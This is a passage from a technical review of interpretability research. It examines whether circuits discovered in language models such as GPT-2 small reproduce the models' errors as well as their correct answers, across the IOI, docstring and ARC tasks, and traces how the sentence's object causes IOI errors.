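Testing several circuit sizes guards against drawing a conclusion from a circuit that is too small. For the tasks from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, along with an empty circuit. At 100% the circuit is the whole model, so both kinds of agreement are perfect and the gap is zero. The informative results are therefore how quickly each rises at smaller sizes. If agreement on errors matches agreement on correct answers only when the circuit contains half the model, the circuit doesn't simplify the model much. Researchers should choose the sizes before they see the test results and state the units, since 26 heads and 26 edges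 are very different amounts of a model. Published manual circuits usually come in only one size, so they can't be tested this way.

A low score could also result from the ablation method. With resample ablation in place of mean ablation, the same 26-head circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. Miller and colleagues argued that the ablation method partly determines the task, so neither result is the true one. A gap that appears under mean, resample and optimal ablation is less likely to be a side effect of one kind of replacement value.

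The choice of replacement prompts matters too. In the IOI tests by Zhang and colleagues, these prompts could have different objects and places as well as different names. If the prompts had kept the original object, the ablated heads could still have passed on information about it. The circuit might then have reproduced an error that depended on the object, even if the heads that caused the error were outside the circuit.

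Researchers who try to repair a circuit by adding components need to compare their additions with random ones of the same size and structure. Any addition makes the circuit more like the full model, so some improvement is likely whatever they add. When Zhang and colleagues extended the IOI circuit, about half of the random extensions reproduced more than 29% of the errors in that test, compared with 14% for the original circuit. A chosen extension therefore has to reproduce considerably more than 29%.

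The other control leaves the circuit unchanged and adds a constant bias to the logit of the subject's name on every prompt. This will reproduce some of the model's errors, because it reverses the circuit's choice where the two names' logits are closest, but it doesn't explain why the model made them. For a fair comparison, the constant should be just large enough to reduce the circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers by as much as the repair does.

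As one remedy, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated outputs with values from prompts the model gets wrong, and error agreement on IOI rose. But the control, a constant bias towards the subject's name, reproduced at least as many errors with about the same downside, so the improvement was not evidence that the circuit had recovered anything specific to those prompts.

### Choosing the candidates

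The number of candidates changes what a given score means. A circuit that guesses at random reproduces half the errors with two candidates, a quarter with four, 7% with 14 and 1% with 100. An error agreement of 50% would therefore be unimpressive on IOI but strong evidence on subtraction.

Random guessing may be too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more common than others. The same problem arises when researchers compare two language models. If most models that miss a question choose option B, two of them choosing B is weak evidence that they work alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends error consistency to questions with several options by assuming that wrong answers are spread evenly among them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimated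 the chance of a match for each pair of their 38 models from the wrong answers of the other 36.

A similar correction would be useful for circuits. In the four-option example above, the circuit was wrong on 70 of the model's errors and gave the same wrong answer as the model on 55 of those, or 79%. If the circuit's wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the match rate would be 33%. But if almost all damaged versions of the model tend to choose option B, 79% may not be much better than chance. Random circuits of the same size could provide a more realistic baseline.

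The version of kappa that Geirhos and colleagues used records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. On tasks with many possible answers, it therefore tests whether the circuit and the model fail on the same prompts, but not whether they give the same wrong answers.

Ranking a short list of candidates also gives different errors from letting the model write freely. Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy both ways on IOI:

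| Model | Free generation | Ranking the two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% |

These figures are rounded, so the last column may not show a few errors. Even so, almost all of the prompts that Llama gets wrong in free generation would move to the correct group under ranking. Presumably Llama often continues the sentence with something other than a name, such as "the".

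The effect is smaller for subtraction but still large. Llama-3.1 8B's error rate was 12% in free generation and 5.6% in the ranking test by Zhang and colleagues.

Ranking suits the IOI circuit because the circuit is meant to explain how the model chooses between two names. Free generation would fill the error group with continuations like "the" or "them", which can be good English and involve a different decision. But a ranking test covers only the choice between the candidates, so a circuit that agrees perfectly with the model on both groups could still be wrong about what GPT-2 small would write.

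Requiring each candidate to be a single token also limits which models researchers can test. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits, so Zhang and colleagues tested subtraction only on Llama. Answers with more than one token would need a different procedure, since the circuit might reproduce the first digit of a wrong answer but not the second.

### Tasks with too few errors or too few successes

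Zhang and colleagues left out addition because Llama made only seven errors on the test set, and a simple multiple-choice task because it made only five. With so few errors, the usual ways of calculating uncertainty become unreliable. If a circuit reproduced none of the seven addition errors, every bootstrap sample would also contain no reproduced errors, so the bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, would run from 0% to about 35%. If the circuit reproduced one error, the Wilson interval would run from about 3% to 51%.

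Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that standard error bars are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 69% of the time with 15 yes-or-no results, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals. With 100 results, the bootstrap intervals contained it 91% of the time. The sample size for A_err is the number of errors, not the number of prompts, so a test set of 1,000 prompts can still yield a very small sample.

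Researchers can get more errors by generating more prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did for IOI. This is easy when the prompts come from templates, but harder for exam questions. Researchers can instead make the prompts more difficult, for example by adding a sentence that repeats the indirect object's name, as Wang and colleagues did. But the resulting errors may have a different cause from errors on ordinary prompts, so a circuit could reproduce one kind and miss the other.

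If the model makes no errors, A_err and the gap are undefined. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small's top answer was always valid on the task of completing a span of years, so Zhang and colleagues excluded that task. A circuit for that task can still be wrong about the model, but this test cannot detect it.

The opposite problem occurs when the model can't do the task. If it gets every prompt wrong, A_ok is undefined. If it gets some right by guessing, both scores exist, but comparing them tells researchers little. GPT-2 small scored 23% on the four-option science questions when Mueller and colleagues ranked the options, slightly worse than guessing. Its correct answers were probably lucky, so there is no successful mechanism to compare with a failing one. A circuit could still reproduce the model's choices, perhaps because both favour a certain letter, but researchers would learn nothing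 about how the model answers science questions.

### Choosing what counts as a match

Zhang and colleagues count a match only when the circuit gives the same answer as the model. This measure is easy to interpret, but it ignores how strongly the circuit and the model prefer that answer. Geng and colleagues note that a small change near a decision boundary can reverse an answer, while a larger change elsewhere may leave it the same. For example, a circuit that changes the model's preference from 4 to 0.1 counts as a match, but one that changes it from −0.05 to +0.05 does not, even though its output is much closer to the model's.

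KL divergence would be a fairer measure of the second circuit, and it doesn't require an answer key. The worst-case test by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso uses it, so the test works even on tasks where the model never errs. They calculated that with 1,282 random samples, the divergence at the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile, so it can serve as an upper limit. But a high divergence need not involve a wrong answer, so this test can't show whether a circuit explains a particular mistake.

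*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also suggests CMD for undesirable behaviour, which is reasonable if that behaviour is common enough to affect the average. For rare errors, researchers would have to calculate CMD separately on the error group.

Requiring an exact match can be too strict when a task has many acceptable answers. If the model completes "from 1741 to 17" with 58 and the circuit completes it with 63, both years are valid. Geng and colleagues accept any valid year for this task, which is sensible for testing the ability to count forwards. But applying the same leniency to errors would mean accepting any invalid year, and a circuit could then pass by failing on the same prompts as the model for a different reason.

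The criterion also affects which circuits are tested. For the IOI and docstring tasks, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest EAP-IG circuit they had evaluated that reached a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on a separate set of prompts. They chose the IOI circuits from Edge Pruning in the same way. They measured faithfulness with the average logit difference, so even circuits found with KL divergence had to meet a threshold that favours correct answers. A researcher mainly interested in errors could also set a minimum for A_err, as long as the final test didn't reuse the prompts used for selection.

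Even perfect agreement on both groups would not prove that a circuit works the same way as the model. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods of sorting a list that always produce the same output by different steps.

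## What the tests found on three groups of tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran their test on IOI, on the docstring task, and on six combinations of model and task from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. On IOI, all four circuits reproduced at least 97% of the model's correct answers under mean ablation, but fewer than half of its errors. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and one docstring circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

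### The tasks and models

On IOI, GPT-2 small ranks the subject's name above the correct name on only 0.9% of prompts, but it can fail much more often when it writes freely. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let it complete 300 IOI prompts and counted anything other than the correct name as a failure. It failed on 61 of them (20.3%). The object was "the keys" in 45 of the prompts, and it failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. Perhaps it often continued with something like "the keys to the house", which wouldn't count as a failure if only the two names were compared.

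The docstring task uses a much smaller model, with four layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each prompt contains a Python function with six arguments and an unfinished description that covers the third and fourth, so the next one should be the fifth. The model has to pick the fifth argument from 14 candidate names, and it got 3,536 of the 10,000 test prompts wrong.

The tasks from the benchmark are subtraction and ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge), a collection of school science questions with an Easy set and a Challenge set. One question is how a tiger gets its stripes, with its environment, food, offspring and parents as the possible answers. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on subtraction and both ARC sets, Gemma-2 2B on both ARC sets, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the Challenge set. Error rates ranged from 5.6% for Llama on subtraction to 46.2% for Qwen on the Challenge questions.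 The researchers used EAP-IG to find the circuit for each model and task.

For ARC, the replacement prompts have the same question and options but label the options with numbers instead of letters. Ablated components can therefore still carry information about which option the model favours, and the circuit may only have to turn this into a letter. That should make errors easier to reproduce, because a mistake about which option is right can reach the output through components outside the circuit.

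### Indirect objects

The table gives the results for IOI and docstring under mean ablation. The last column is the agreement gap after pairing errors with correct answers that had similar margins.

| Circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Gap (points) | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 | 79.8 |
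| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Docstring, manual | 8 heads | 77.1% | 35.8% | 41.3 | 37.1 |
| Docstring, small ACDC | 52 edges | 74.8% | 37.2% | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Docstring, large ACDC | 129 edges | 67.7% | 53.3% | 14.4 | 8.3 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 65.6% | 69.4% | −3.8 | −12.6 |

The three automated methods used KL divergence to search for IOI circuits. KL divergence doesn't reward correct answers, yet two of the methods did slightly worse on errors than the manual circuit. So a search target that rewards correct answers can't be the only reason circuits miss errors.

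The EAP-IG circuit reproduced the most errors, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges. That is about 25 times as many as the Edge Pruning circuits, which reproduced roughly a quarter as many errors. Some of EAP-IG's advantage may come from its circuit's size, since a larger circuit is more likely to include whatever causes a given error. Even so, the EAP-IG circuit failed to reproduce more than 500 of the 884 errors.

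Faithfulness scores were a poor guide to this. Under resample ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits had an average faithfulness of 1.002, an almost perfect score, but reproduced only 17.6% of the errors. Under mean ablation their faithfulness was 1.486, so they favoured the correct name much more strongly than the model does. This would turn some narrow errors into correct answers, but it can't be the only cause of the low error agreement. The ACDC circuit under optimal ablation had the lowest error agreement in any of the IOI tests (8.1%), yet its faithfulness was 0.869, so on average it favoured the correct name less than the model does.

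### Docstrings

Circuits do not always reproduce correct answers better than errors. On the docstring task, the EAP-IG circuit gave the model's exact wrong answer on 69.4% of errors, far more often than guessing would, and matched 65.6% of the correct answers.

The docstring circuit isn't particularly good, though. It disagrees with the model on about a third of all prompts, and it includes 500 of the model's 1,281 edges, or 39% (using the counting method that gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges). It would probably not satisfy a researcher who wanted a simple explanation of the model.

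The other three docstring circuits show why overall agreement is misleading. The large ACDC circuit reproduces 53.3% of the model's errors, while the manual circuit reproduces only 35.8%. Their overall agreement is still almost identical because the manual circuit matches the model more often on correct answers. When agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors are weighted by how often the model is right and wrong, the manual circuit scores 62.5%, the large ACDC circuit 62.6% and the small one 61.5%.

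Faithfulness is worse than uninformative here. Under mean ablation, it ranks the four circuits in exactly the opposite order to error agreement:

- The manual circuit has a faithfulness of 1.017 and reproduces the fewest errors.
- The small ACDC circuit is next on both measures, with a faithfulness of 0.990.
- The large ACDC circuit has a faithfulness of 0.729.
- The EAP-IG circuit has the lowest faithfulness, 0.651, and reproduces the most errors.

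This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are only four circuits, and it disappears under the other two ablation methods. But a researcher who used mean ablation and chose the most faithful circuit would have picked the worst one for studying errors.

Under resample ablation, the manual circuit's gap shrank from 41.3 points to 8.2, mostly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Error agreement rose by only about 3 points. The circuit then disagreed with the model on more than half of all prompts.

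*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that 17 of 59 circuits found with EAP had a faithfulness below 0.3 even on the kind of data used to find them. The paper advises against treating differences between such weak circuits as evidence about mechanisms. The docstring circuit is not that weak, but its 8.2-point gap mostly shows that it has stopped working properly.

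### Rare errors

The examples used to find a circuit on IOI include very few errors, but errors are common on ARC, so a shortage of them can't explain the ARC results. Zhang and colleagues used 1,119 Challenge questions to find circuits in Gemma, and the model got 430 of them (38.4%) wrong. The circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors.

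With four options, some of these matches will be luck. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is weak evidence that a circuit and a model use similar algorithms, since two very different functions can give the same output for one input. If the Gemma circuit either tracked the model's answer or guessed at random among the four letters, it would have to track the model on about 74% of correct answers and 39% of errors to get the reported scores. The real circuit is unlikely to be that simple, but the calculation suggests that the raw figures understate how much better the circuit tracks the model on correct answers than on errors.

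Showing the search more errors helps on IOI. Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised error agreement to 37.0%, but reweighting only makes the same few errors count for more. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a set of 500 errors and 500 correct answers, with many more distinct errors. Error agreement reached 44.2%. Correct agreement was 91.4%, about the same as with reweighting.

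So variety seems to matter as well as weight, although the second experiment also changed the number and mix of correct prompts. The circuits still miss over half of the errors, and some of the gain could come from circuits that are more biased towards the subject's name.

### Narrow margins

When Zhang and colleagues matched errors with correct answers by margin, the IOI gap remained for all four circuits under all three ablation methods. Under mean ablation, matching barely changed the gap for the manual circuit but reduced it from 57.4 points to 39.5 for EAP-IG, so narrow margins explain nearly a third of the EAP-IG gap. They explain more than half of it under resample ablation, where matching reduced it from 46.4 points to 21.6.

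The matched results also show whether a circuit distinguishes the model's errors from its narrow successes. Under mean ablation, the ACDC circuit chose the subject's name on 8.9% of the close calls that the model got right and 11.3% of those that the model got wrong. These rates are nearly the same, so the circuit contains very little of whatever decides close cases in GPT-2 small. The EAP-IG circuit separates the two groups better, with rates of 18.1% and 42.4%.

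The results on ARC were different. Llama's circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers on the Challenge questions and 54.9% of its errors. But when Zhang and colleagues looked only at correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors, agreement on them dropped to 46.7%, lower than for the errors. The test set contains only 122 errors, so this 8-point difference amounts to about ten questions and could be chance. Either way, the circuit is unreliable when Llama's margins are small, and these results show no sign of a bias towards correct answers.

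The circuit still misses nearly half of Llama's errors, so it can't explain them. But a researcher trying to improve it should probably look for components that make it more precise in general, rather than a separate mechanism that produces wrong answers.

Matching doesn't remove every gap on ARC. For Gemma on the Easy questions, gaps of 15.3 to 21.2 points remained in circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges. The gap is harder to explain away here than for Llama on the Challenge questions, even though Gemma's average score is much better. Across all sizes, Gemma's CMD (the distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best) was 0.039, compared with 0.160 for Llama.

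On docstring prompts, matching changed most of the gaps only slightly. But it increased the EAP-IG circuit's advantage on errors, moving the gap from −3.8 to −12.6 points under mean ablation and from zero to −9.0 under resample ablation. Nearly every docstring error had a match, so discarding unmatched errors doesn't explain the reversal.

The subtraction results are inconclusive, because so few of Llama's errors had a match.

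### The ablation method

A circuit might miss errors because the replacement values interfere with it. Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can change a model's output. Deletion removes information about the current prompt. Spoofing supplies wrong information through the replacement value, so that later components process the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

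The docstring circuit provides a clear case of spoofing. Seven of the ten worst failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found under resample ablation involved the same replacement prompt, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word didn't appear in the prompt it was supposed to complete.

Optimal ablation is designed to minimize spoofing. Li and Janson proved that no other replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt keeps the ablated model closer to the full one on average. So if mean or resample ablation of a component causes a larger loss, the excess must come from spoofing. For the typical component on IOI, the loss from optimal ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation and 18% of that from resample ablation.

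Under optimal ablation, the four IOI circuits reproduced more than 99% of correct answers but only between 8.1% and 44.0% of errors. The manual circuit reproduced only 10.0% of errors, less than under mean ablation. These results suggest that spoofing is not the main reason circuits miss IOI errors, since optimal ablation should then have recovered many of them.

This is fairly strong evidence that the circuits lack information that the model uses when it makes these mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues fitted the constants by minimising the average KL divergence, and the model makes errors on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts. Those errors therefore had little influence on the choice of constants, and the fitting might even have made error agreement worse.

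Resample ablation had the opposite effect, raising error agreement for all four IOI circuits, to between 17.6% and 51.4%, and lowering correct agreement to between 91.2% and 97.8%. The manual circuit appears to improve most, but much of its gain probably came from choosing the subject's name more often whether or not the model did. On the matched close calls, it chose the subject's name on 40.0% of the model's errors and 28.7% of the model's correct answers. That difference of 11 points is barely larger than the 10 points under mean ablation.

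The ablation method matters even more on docstring prompts. The EAP-IG circuit had no gap under resample ablation and a slightly negative one under mean ablation, but under optimal ablation it has a gap of 29.9 points, with correct agreement of 89.9% and error agreement of 60.0%. This is arguably the circuit's best result, because it agrees with the model on 79% of all prompts instead of 67%. The counterexample therefore depends on the ablation method, and the circuit matches the model less closely when it has no gap.

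Geng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they compared circuits without using a discovery method. They made same-size variants of published circuits by swapping some components for others, and again counted the pairs in which the worse variant had the better faithfulness score. They always used resample ablation to decide which variant was worse. For IOI, the worse variant had the better score in 6.1% of pairs when they calculated faithfulness with resample ablation and in 24.7% with mean ablation. For the task with years, the figure rose from 4.4% with resample ablation to 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than chance.

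On IOI, the ablation method matters less to the main conclusion, because all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation method have gaps of at least 46 points.

### Correcting the output

A circuit could contain the right computation but have a consistent bias in its output, such as giving option B slightly too little weight on every question. A researcher could correct the bias by adding a constant to the logit of B, without changing the circuit.

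Zhang and colleagues tried this on the Challenge questions, using the Qwen circuit with about 2% of the edges. They fitted a constant for each letter and tested the result on 169 held-out questions. Error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% (19 more of the 78 errors), and correct agreement rose from 59.3% to 70.3% (10 more of the 91 correct answers).

This is one of the more successful remedies because it improved both kinds of agreement, and it also shrank the gap from about 21 points to 7.5. At least in this case, much of the problem was that the circuit favoured the wrong letters overall.

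But the correction doesn't explain why the circuit had this bias. Ablation may have introduced it. Or Qwen itself may be biased towards certain letters because of components outside the circuit, in which case the fitted constants substitute for a missing part of the mechanism. These explanations call for different changes to the circuit, and a researcher can't tell from the better agreement which one is right.

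Simpler corrections worked less well. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted a circuit until it made as many errors as the model, it did not consistently make the same errors. Adjusting it further could make it reproduce more of the model's errors, but only by also making it wrong on more of the prompts that the model gets right.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results show that a good predictor of errors can be misleading about their cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into thousands of simpler features, to look for features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed. The strongest one, which had an automatic label about cryptographic keys, was active on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. A natural guess is that the word "keys" activates this feature, which then interferes with the choice of name.

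To test whether the feature caused the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed it from the model on the 45 prompts about keys. Accuracy should have risen if it did, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature predicted failure very well because it detected the word "keys".

### Differences between the tasks

In most of these tests, a high score on correct answers or on average faithfulness did not guarantee that a circuit would reproduce the model's errors. This held for small and larger models, for manual and automated circuits, and whether errors were rare or common. The docstring circuits showed the opposite pattern, so researchers need to measure agreement on both correct answers and errors instead of assuming that agreement on errors is lower.

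The reasons circuits miss errors seem to vary by task. In some ARC settings, much of the gap comes from imprecision on close questions, and in another, a biased output explains part of it. On docstring prompts, the size and direction of the gap depend on the circuit and the ablation method. IOI was the only task where a large gap remained for every circuit after Zhang and colleagues changed the ablation method and matched the margins.

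IOI is also an unusual task. GPT-2 small is right 99% of the time, there are only two possible answers, and the sentences come from a few templates. A circuit can get almost every prompt right by finding the name that isn't repeated, so it can leave out anything that only occasionally changes the model's choice. On ARC, the models get up to 46% of questions wrong, and there may be no single reliable method for a circuit to isolate.

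These features make IOI a poor basis for estimating how many errors circuits miss in general, but a good place to look for the missing computations. The errors are easy to generate, and the manual circuit already has a detailed explanation. The simpler causes also account for little of that circuit's gap, so the 26 heads probably leave out something specific that GPT-2 small does on those 884 prompts.

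## Why the indirect-object circuit misses the model's errors

Zhang and colleagues added more attention heads to the 26-head circuit until it reproduced most of GPT-2 small's errors, then traced how the added heads changed the answer. Many of the errors depended on the object in the sentence, such as the bone that Courtney gives away. The object plays no part in the original explanation of the circuit.

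### Searching for the missing heads

The original circuit includes each head at only one position in the sentence. Head 0.1, for example, is included only at the subject's second mention, and an average replaces its output everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched for combinations of a head and a position to add to the circuit. They used 25 positions, including the names, the start and end of the prompt, and others defined by their distance from the end. With 144 heads, this gives 3,600 combinations. The circuit already had 26, leaving 3,574 possible additions.

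They scored each enlarged circuit with this formula:

score = A_err − 8 × max(0, d − 0.005) − λP

Here d is the drop in agreement on correct answers from the original circuit, and P is the average number of added head outputs per prompt. A drop of up to half a percentage point carries no penalty. Beyond that, each further point lost counts as much as losing 8 points of agreement on errors.

This scoring is lenient towards circuits that lose correct answers. The model got 463 of the training set's 42,584 prompts wrong, so correct answers outnumbered errors by 91 to 1. A score based on overall agreement would have deducted 91 points instead of 8.

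The last term keeps the circuit small. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with λ set to 0.0005 and again with 0.002. At the higher value, an extra output has to raise error agreement by 0.2 points, or about one training error, to be worth adding.

Testing every possible addition in every round would have taken too long, so they used gradients to shortlist candidates. They gave each omitted output an adjustable gate, where 0 means the average output and 1 means the real one. The gradient estimates how much opening a gate slightly would help. In each round, they fully opened the gates with the highest estimates, testing the top 4 separately and in pairs, and then the top 4, 8 and 16 together. They added the best-scoring combination to the circuit. They also tried removing earlier additions that had become unnecessary.

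Candidate circuits were compared on 17,416 validation prompts with different pairs of names. Those that lost more than half a point of correct agreement were rejected, and the smallest remaining circuit that kept at least 90% of the best improvement in error agreement was chosen. After further pruning, 63 additions remained, giving the extended circuit 89 combinations of head and position, more than three times as many as the original.

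### Testing the extended circuit

Zhang and colleagues then tested the circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. They compared it with the original circuit and a version of the original that had a constant bias towards the subject's name. The counts here are calculated from their percentages.

| Circuit | Errors reproduced | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
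| Original | 32 | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Original with a bias towards the subject | 46 | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Extended | 169 | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors than the original but 106 fewer correct answers. The biased circuit loses about the same number of correct answers but reproduces only 14 more errors than the original. The extension therefore does much more than make the circuit choose the subject's name more often.

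Random extensions with a matching structure also reproduced more of the errors than the original circuit did, with a median of 29.3%, but the best reproduced only 41.3%.

How many correct answers the extension loses is less certain. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was supposed to allow. If errors were as common in this sample as in the main test, the extension would have lost about 44 of the model's correct answers and gained only about 27 of its errors, so it would agree with the model on fewer prompts overall than the original circuit does.

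The result is more favourable under resample ablation, where the extension raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. A simple bias towards the subject couldn't easily improve both. The additions also worked with replacement values that the search had not used, although the 20-point gain on errors was smaller than the 61-point gain with the values it had used.

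### How the object changes the answer

On the prompt about Sara and Courtney, the S-inhibition heads in the original circuit steer the name movers away from "Courtney", so the name movers copy "Sara".

This depends on the inhibition signal being right. Wang and colleagues found that the signal has two parts, one for the position of the subject's first mention and one for the name itself. They changed each part separately and found that this formula roughly predicts the average logit difference:

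logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each part is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. Reversing only the position part made the model prefer the subject's name, with an actual logit difference of −0.99.

The extended circuit includes heads that carry information from the word "bone" and change the inhibition signal. The name movers then attend more to Courtney and copy the wrong name.

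Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 137 errors that the extension added. They isolated the part of the S-inhibition heads' output that comes from attending to the subject's second mention, and measured how it differed between the original and extended circuits. They then inserted only this difference into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, leaving the keys and values unchanged. With this change, the original circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

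So the original circuit already contains the heads that write the wrong answer. It gets these prompts right because its S-inhibition heads don't receive the same input as in the full model. Section 1 raised the possibility that "Courtney" results from interference elsewhere in the model. There does seem to be interference, but it acts through the same heads that normally find the right name, rather than through a separate mechanism that outputs "Courtney".

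The word "bone" comes after the second "Courtney", and tokens in GPT-2 small can't attend to later tokens, so "bone" can't change what the model stores at that name. It can only have this effect by changing how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to the name. Presumably they attend to it less, which would weaken the signal to avoid Courtney.

To check that the object was responsible, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the same prompts with the object changed to "snack", so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to". They then ran the extended circuit on the original prompts, but replaced the information the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", leaving the attention weights unchanged. This restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

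They then repeated the test but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, so that the change of object couldn't affect them. This undid 68 of the 107 corrections, so in those cases the object had its effect through the S-inhibition heads. In the other 39, changing the object still fixed the answer, so the object must also act by another path.

Changing only the information from the object changed the answer, which is good evidence that the object affects the choice of name. But Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters. They also used only one replacement word, so it's hard to tell whether words like "bone" are unusually harmful or "snack" is unusually helpful.

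The 137 prompts are also a selected group, since they are only the errors that the extension added to those the circuit reproduces. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors in the test, and these could have other causes. The 120 errors reproduced through the inhibition signal are just over half of the 225.

These results support uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that something outside the circuit responds to the object, but they don't specifically support the idea that romantic contexts are special. Their prompts used eight objects: a ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. The circuit and the model differed greatly for kisses and necklaces, but also for some of the other objects and some combinations of object and place.

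### Prompts about keys

In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of prompts about keys and 7.5% of the others. This seems at first to show a much stronger effect of the object. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the failure rate for keys ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. The published figure is the highest of the five, but the effect is clearly real.

The effect may not be on the choice between the names, though. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used greedy decoding, in which the model writes its most probable token at each step, so a continuation like "the" counts as a failure. Their overall accuracy of 79.7% therefore isn't comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found by comparing only the two names.

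The paper doesn't report which words GPT-2 small wrote instead of the correct name, so we can't tell from it how many of the failures involved the subject's name. Other evidence suggests that many did not. In the 20 worst cases listed by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, the model's second choice after the correct name was "the" or "her" in 15 cases and the subject's name in only five. The model could easily rank "the" first after "the keys to".

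Moghadasi and Ghaderi released the model's predictions, so someone could check this. It would be better to compare the two names' logits on the 45 prompts about keys. If the correct name still has the higher logit on nearly all of them, we can learn little from these prompts about the errors Zhang and colleagues studied.

The wording of the usual IOI tests may also exclude such prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their objects come from the original study, but the templates Wang and colleagues published put "a" before the object, which would produce the ungrammatical "a keys".

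Removing the feature most associated with failure did not restore accuracy on these prompts, and that feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. A simple classifier could predict failure about as well from the model's raw activations as from the 100 features most associated with failure.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that removing the feature might not help because it is a side effect of damage that had already happened, because the cause is spread over several features, or because they needed to intervene in an earlier layer. They removed only one feature at one layer, so the result doesn't rule out the object as a cause. Zhang and colleagues changed the information that many heads carried from the object, which restored the correct answer on most of the prompts they tested.

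### How the correct name becomes harder to find

The second route that Zhang and colleagues found starts at the correct name. The name movers can miss that name even if their queries are unchanged, because its key may match those queries less well.

The extension restores five heads in the first layer (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10) at the position of the correct name. Two of them, 0.1 and 0.10, are also in the original circuit, but only as duplicate-token heads at the subject's second mention. Together with later MLPs, the five heads change how the model represents the correct name, which changes the name movers' keys.

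In Zhang and colleagues' example, the correct name is "Katie", but the model gives "Vanessa" a higher logit. The changed key favours "Vanessa" in two ways. It makes the ordinary name movers retrieve less of "Katie", so they raise its logit less, and it makes a negative name mover retrieve more of "Katie", which lowers its logit further.

To test this route, they copied the name movers' keys at the correct name from the extended circuit into the original one. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 35 of the 137 prompts. Copying the keys at either mention of the subject, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none of the errors.

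This route therefore explains fewer errors than the inhibition signal, and the two overlap. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, either change alone is enough on at least 18 prompts.

Wang and colleagues considered the keys in 2022 but concentrated on the queries instead. The correct name comes early in the sentence, before either name is repeated, so they expected its key to contain little information about the task. Their focus on the queries was reasonable for explaining how the model succeeds, but a key without information about the task can still cause an error if it makes one name slightly harder to retrieve than another.

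### What the negative name movers do

The negative name movers are an obvious candidate for the cause of the model's errors, since they lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text instead of IOI prompts, and found that it mainly suppresses copying. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and head 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

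They measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains by deleting everything else the head does. The KL divergence from the normal model was 76.9% smaller than when they removed the head's direct effect on the output altogether, so they concluded that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

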